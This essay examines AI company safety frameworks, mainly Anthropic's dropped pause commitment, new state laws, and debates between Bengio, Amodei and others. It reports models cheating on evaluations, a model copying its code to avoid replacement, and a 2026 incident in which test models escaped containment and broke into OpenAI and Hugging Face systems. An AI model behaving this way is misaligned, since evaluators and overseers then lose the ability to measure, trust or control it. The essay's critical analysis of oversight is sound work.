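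Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any if-then commitment has this weakness when the same company runs the tests, interprets them and pays for the response.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up, because the old promise already had an exception. The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause was unlikely, but they still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release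 models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep.

Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim of the policies, which were meant to push companies to prepare. He argues that they could do this without being ironclad, because companies would be embarrassed to miss their own targets. Critics who replied to his post recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company in advance. One objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now believe Anthropic broke its word.

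The critics have a good point about the definition. Karnofsky's 2024 paper described if-then commitments as including a promise to delay development or deployment if the safeguards were not ready. But the same paper recommended escape clauses for companies whose competitors ignored the rules, so careful readers had some warning. Nobody should have assumed the promise would hold without wider agreement, which Karnofsky had said from the start was necessary.

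In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and similar in cost. When it reaches its threshold for automated research, it has committed unilaterally to pursuing the relevant goals on that list, which is much weaker than stopping. The April revision adds that Anthropic remains free to pause if it sees fit.

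OpenAI's framework is firmer, at least in the version the 2026 edition covers, which retains the halt at its "Critical" level. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without being as transparent about it.

### What the law now requires

State laws now require some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require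 annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A reply to Karnofsky's post points out that the California and New York laws also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes it riskier for a company to ignore its rules, but the company still writes them. While SB 53 was in force, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and it now keeps a separate framework to meet its legal obligations.

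The European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, comes closer to setting a real condition on development. Its Measure 4.2, as quoted in the same reply, commits companies to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are "acceptable". The commenter adds that in practice a company makes that determination using the methods in its own safety framework.

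## Bengio's own view of company frameworks, and the replies to it

Separately from the Report, Yoshua Bengio has argued that developers should prove to outsiders that their most powerful models are safe. He has said little about the companies' frameworks. Of his main public statements between 2024 and 2026, only the earliest deals directly with if-then commitments, and it supports them as a temporary measure.

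### A bridge to regulation

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked major AI companies to set out if-then commitments promptly. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, a day before the UK Government published the Seoul commitments. The 25 authors wanted the commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, but meant them only "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". Regulators would then draw on the best commitments to write standards for every company.

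The paper asked much more of governments. It called for laws whose requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows, which is the if-then idea with a government in charge. Developers would have to make a safety case showing that their plans keep risks "within acceptable limits". Governments would need the power to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it until adequate protections were ready.

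Their reason was that tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous capability. On the evidence dilemma, they wrote that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation".

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper written for the Bletchley summit, rejected voluntary commitments outright, arguing that "responsible scaling" and similar promises would be insufficient. Bengio and his co-authors did not reject such commitments entirely.

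### From regulation to a different kind of AI

In 2025 Bengio focused more on how developers build AI. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world instead of pursuing goals in it. Developers could use it to monitor AI agents, which act on their own. He still wanted regulation, and in an interview for the Bend Bulletin's *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025), he treated California's decision to block SB 1047, an AI safety bill, as a sign of growing government apathy.

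In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer models away from commercial pressures. He said in his announcement that he created it in response to evidence that frontier models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception, hacking and self-preservation (Fortune, 2025). In *How to Make AI Safe*, Bengio (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned that it was due to be replaced and inserted its code into the computer where its successor would run. He acknowledges that such examples came from controlled settings and had no major consequences.

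That October he also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to CyberScoop, the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. The ban is stricter than anything demanded in the *Science* paper, but the statement concerns a future kind of system and does not assess the frameworks that companies use now.

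### The incidents of 2026 and what Bengio said about them

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in July 2026. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model running under reduced safeguards was mainly responsible, and one main reason for the break-ins was that agents were looking for solutions so they could cheat on the test. No human had directed the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also covers a similar incident at Anthropic.

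The incident exposes a gap in any commitment that requires safeguards only before release. OpenAI didn't intend to release the model that caused the harm, and the harm happened during the kind of testing that frameworks rely on.

In a blog post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggests that this behaviour comes from how models are trained. Models first learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then train them by trial and error, making behaviour that scores well more likely. The resulting system acts as if it were seeking reward, and a larger model trained for longer is better at finding ways to get it, including ways nobody intended. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so the system may pursue those too. Bengio presents these as hypotheses. OpenAI's investigation gives them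 some support, since it found that training had reinforced complex cheating in the run-up to the incident.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, Bengio says that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He asks that developers show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy", and he wants licences and compulsory liability insurance. He criticises the lack of technical solutions and companies that say they are trapped in a race, but he doesn't mention safety frameworks.

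Bengio's open letter to laboratory employees, *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), followed on 8 October and comes closer to the subject of company frameworks. He writes that the companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race" and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. These efforts could include the frameworks, but he doesn't single them out.

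Five days later, he and more than 400 other members of the scientific community called for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI systems and to record failures. The proposal concerns incidents rather than company policies. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), they want developers to report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports.

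### How well the argument holds up

Bengio has not set out a formal case against relying on company promises, but the parts of one appear in his paper and his speech. The possible harm is extreme, no method yet shows that very capable systems are safe, and the companies judging the danger are also competing with each other. Developers should therefore have to prove safety to outsiders before they proceed.

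The claim about extreme harm is the hardest to test. The July incident shows that agents can attack real companies without being instructed to. In 2025, Bengio could illustrate this only with experiments. But the damage was limited, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no customer data was stolen. Predicting a catastrophe from this incident requires extrapolation, and Bengio himself told the Council that the future "remains uncertain and debated". Still, precaution requires only that the chance of catastrophe be large enough to matter, and the incident makes that chance harder to dismiss.

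There is better evidence that nobody can yet show such systems are safe. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Fortune (2026) reported on 22 July that METR couldn't confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. A safety case for a model like this can't rely heavily on test scores.

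The problem is less severe for weaker models. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that it is easier to show a system is safe when its capabilities are limited, and METR's reviewers relied on limited capabilities in October when they judged Anthropic's current risk to be low. Bengio's alternative is also unproven. In Transformer's *‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* in February 2026, he answered "I really don't know" when asked whether researchers could solve alignment in time. By October he had "never been more confident" that AI was on a path to staying under human control, but he cited new funding for LawZero rather than a research result.

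Companies still judge themselves on the decisions that matter most. After the July incident, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the "critical" level in its policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and delayed some training runs, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. But under the policy, OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted to a related problem with his company's risk reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

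Even if all of this is right, a requirement to prove safety would amount to a ban on the most powerful systems for as long as no method can provide the proof. Bengio may accept that, since he told the Council that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Someone must also be able to judge the proof. The *Science* paper acknowledged that governments might not build enough expertise quickly, which was one reason for putting the burden on developers. But a regulator that can't run the tests may also struggle to spot a bad safety case.

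Bengio's statements differ in how strict a standard they imply. The phrase "acceptable limits", in *Science*, allows for some risk. The speech sounds more absolute, with companies having to prove that their products "will not be dangerous". Yet Bengio compares AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where regulators license products that still carry some risk. In his October letter, he writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", but he does so in a passage about how similar his message to the Council was to those of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and he credits some of the wording there to Altman. It is not clear that Bengio would refuse a licence to a system with a tiny but measurable risk.

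### The case for reducing risk instead

Amodei makes the opposing case in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he adds that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them "very small".

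On this view, a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it. It can develop safeguards that others copy, and compete for staff on its safety record. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. If Anthropic left the frontier, its rivals would no longer face that pressure and could take the lead. A modest standard that several companies follow would therefore make the world safer than an absolute one that nobody meets.

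A sum with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if a careful company stays at the frontier and 8% if it stops alone and others take over. Suppose also that its stopping might prompt a general agreement that cuts the chance to 1%. If *k* is the chance of such an agreement, stopping is better when:

*k* × 1% + (1 − *k*) × 8% < 5%

That requires *k* to be above about 43%. But if the company is only slightly more careful than its rivals, so that the risk rises to 5.5% when it stops, *k* needs to be only about 11%. Bengio writes in his letter that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, which fits the second case better. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", which makes staying less attractive.

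Bengio asked the Security Council for rules that bind every company and country, not for one company to stop alone. The objection is stronger against his letter to employees, because if the most worried researchers leave, the less worried ones will build the next model. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Those who leave could also help him at LawZero, which needs staff.

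Rules for all companies would avoid the problem of one company stopping alone, but they could be badly designed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licences could leave AI in a few companies' hands, which is awkward for Bengio because he lists the concentration of power among his three global threats. The *Science* paper partly answers this concern by exempting small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. That would protect many researchers, but not a new company trying to compete at the frontier.

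Some critics doubt that extreme scenarios deserve this much attention. A press report on LawZero, *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users*, notes that many of its funders belong to the effective altruism movement, which critics accuse of focusing on hypothetical scenarios while ignoring current harms such as bias and inaccuracies. The July incident weakens the charge that the dangers are purely hypothetical, but it does not show that the worst dangers are likely. If those are very unlikely, requiring proof before training would delay useful medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety.

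The two sides come closest on international agreement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a deal. If that fails and China's government seems determined to race, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing. So a strong supporter of a pause accepts part of Amodei's reasoning as a fallback, but disagrees with him about how hard to try for an agreement first.

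### What the companies conceded in November

Bengio told the Council about the companies: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the delay. He thereby concedes that safeguards can lag behind what the next model needs, and that one company can slow down without waiting for the others.

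It doesn't show that a company could delay for much longer without losing its lead. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, and far less than the years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are necessary. Lifland calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough".

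In February, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause, so no commitment required this delay, and the company chose both the standard and the timing. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He now wants legislation that covers risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. That brings him closer to Bengio on who should set the rules, though not on how strict they should be.

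Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits together. The proposal is close to an if-then commitment for the whole industry.

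However, the limits would be "evolving", and the principle does not specify who would judge the safeguards. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too harsh if an outside body sets the thresholds, but fair if the companies can raise them whenever their models approach them.

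Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked after Amodei's first essay whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want a slower race and still prefer rules that protect its lead.

### Bengio's two roles

Bengio's campaigning raises a fair question about the Report's impartiality. He chairs a review that recommends no policy, but he personally asks governments for licences and an international regulator. He also has a stake in the debate through LawZero, which has a stronger case for support if governments believe that current training methods are unsafe. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

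Bengio has tried to keep his role as chair separate from his own views as a researcher. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Transformer noted when he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair, such as when he said an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. The two roles are hard to separate in practice. In the same interview, he said that risk management was falling behind AI's capabilities, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". That goes beyond a summary of the science, though it isn't a policy recommendation.

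Ciarán Seoighe objected to the interim edition's negative tone, not to Bengio's advocacy, though a reader worried about the chair's influence might look for that kind of slant. The later editions give some evidence against such a slant. Between 2025 and 2026, the Report became more wary of acting early, while Bengio's public demands grew stricter. Its assessment of the safety frameworks is also milder than his language about the companies. His influence could still show in less visible choices, such as the decision to concentrate on emerging risks, and the disclaimer about the chair's views can't rule that out.
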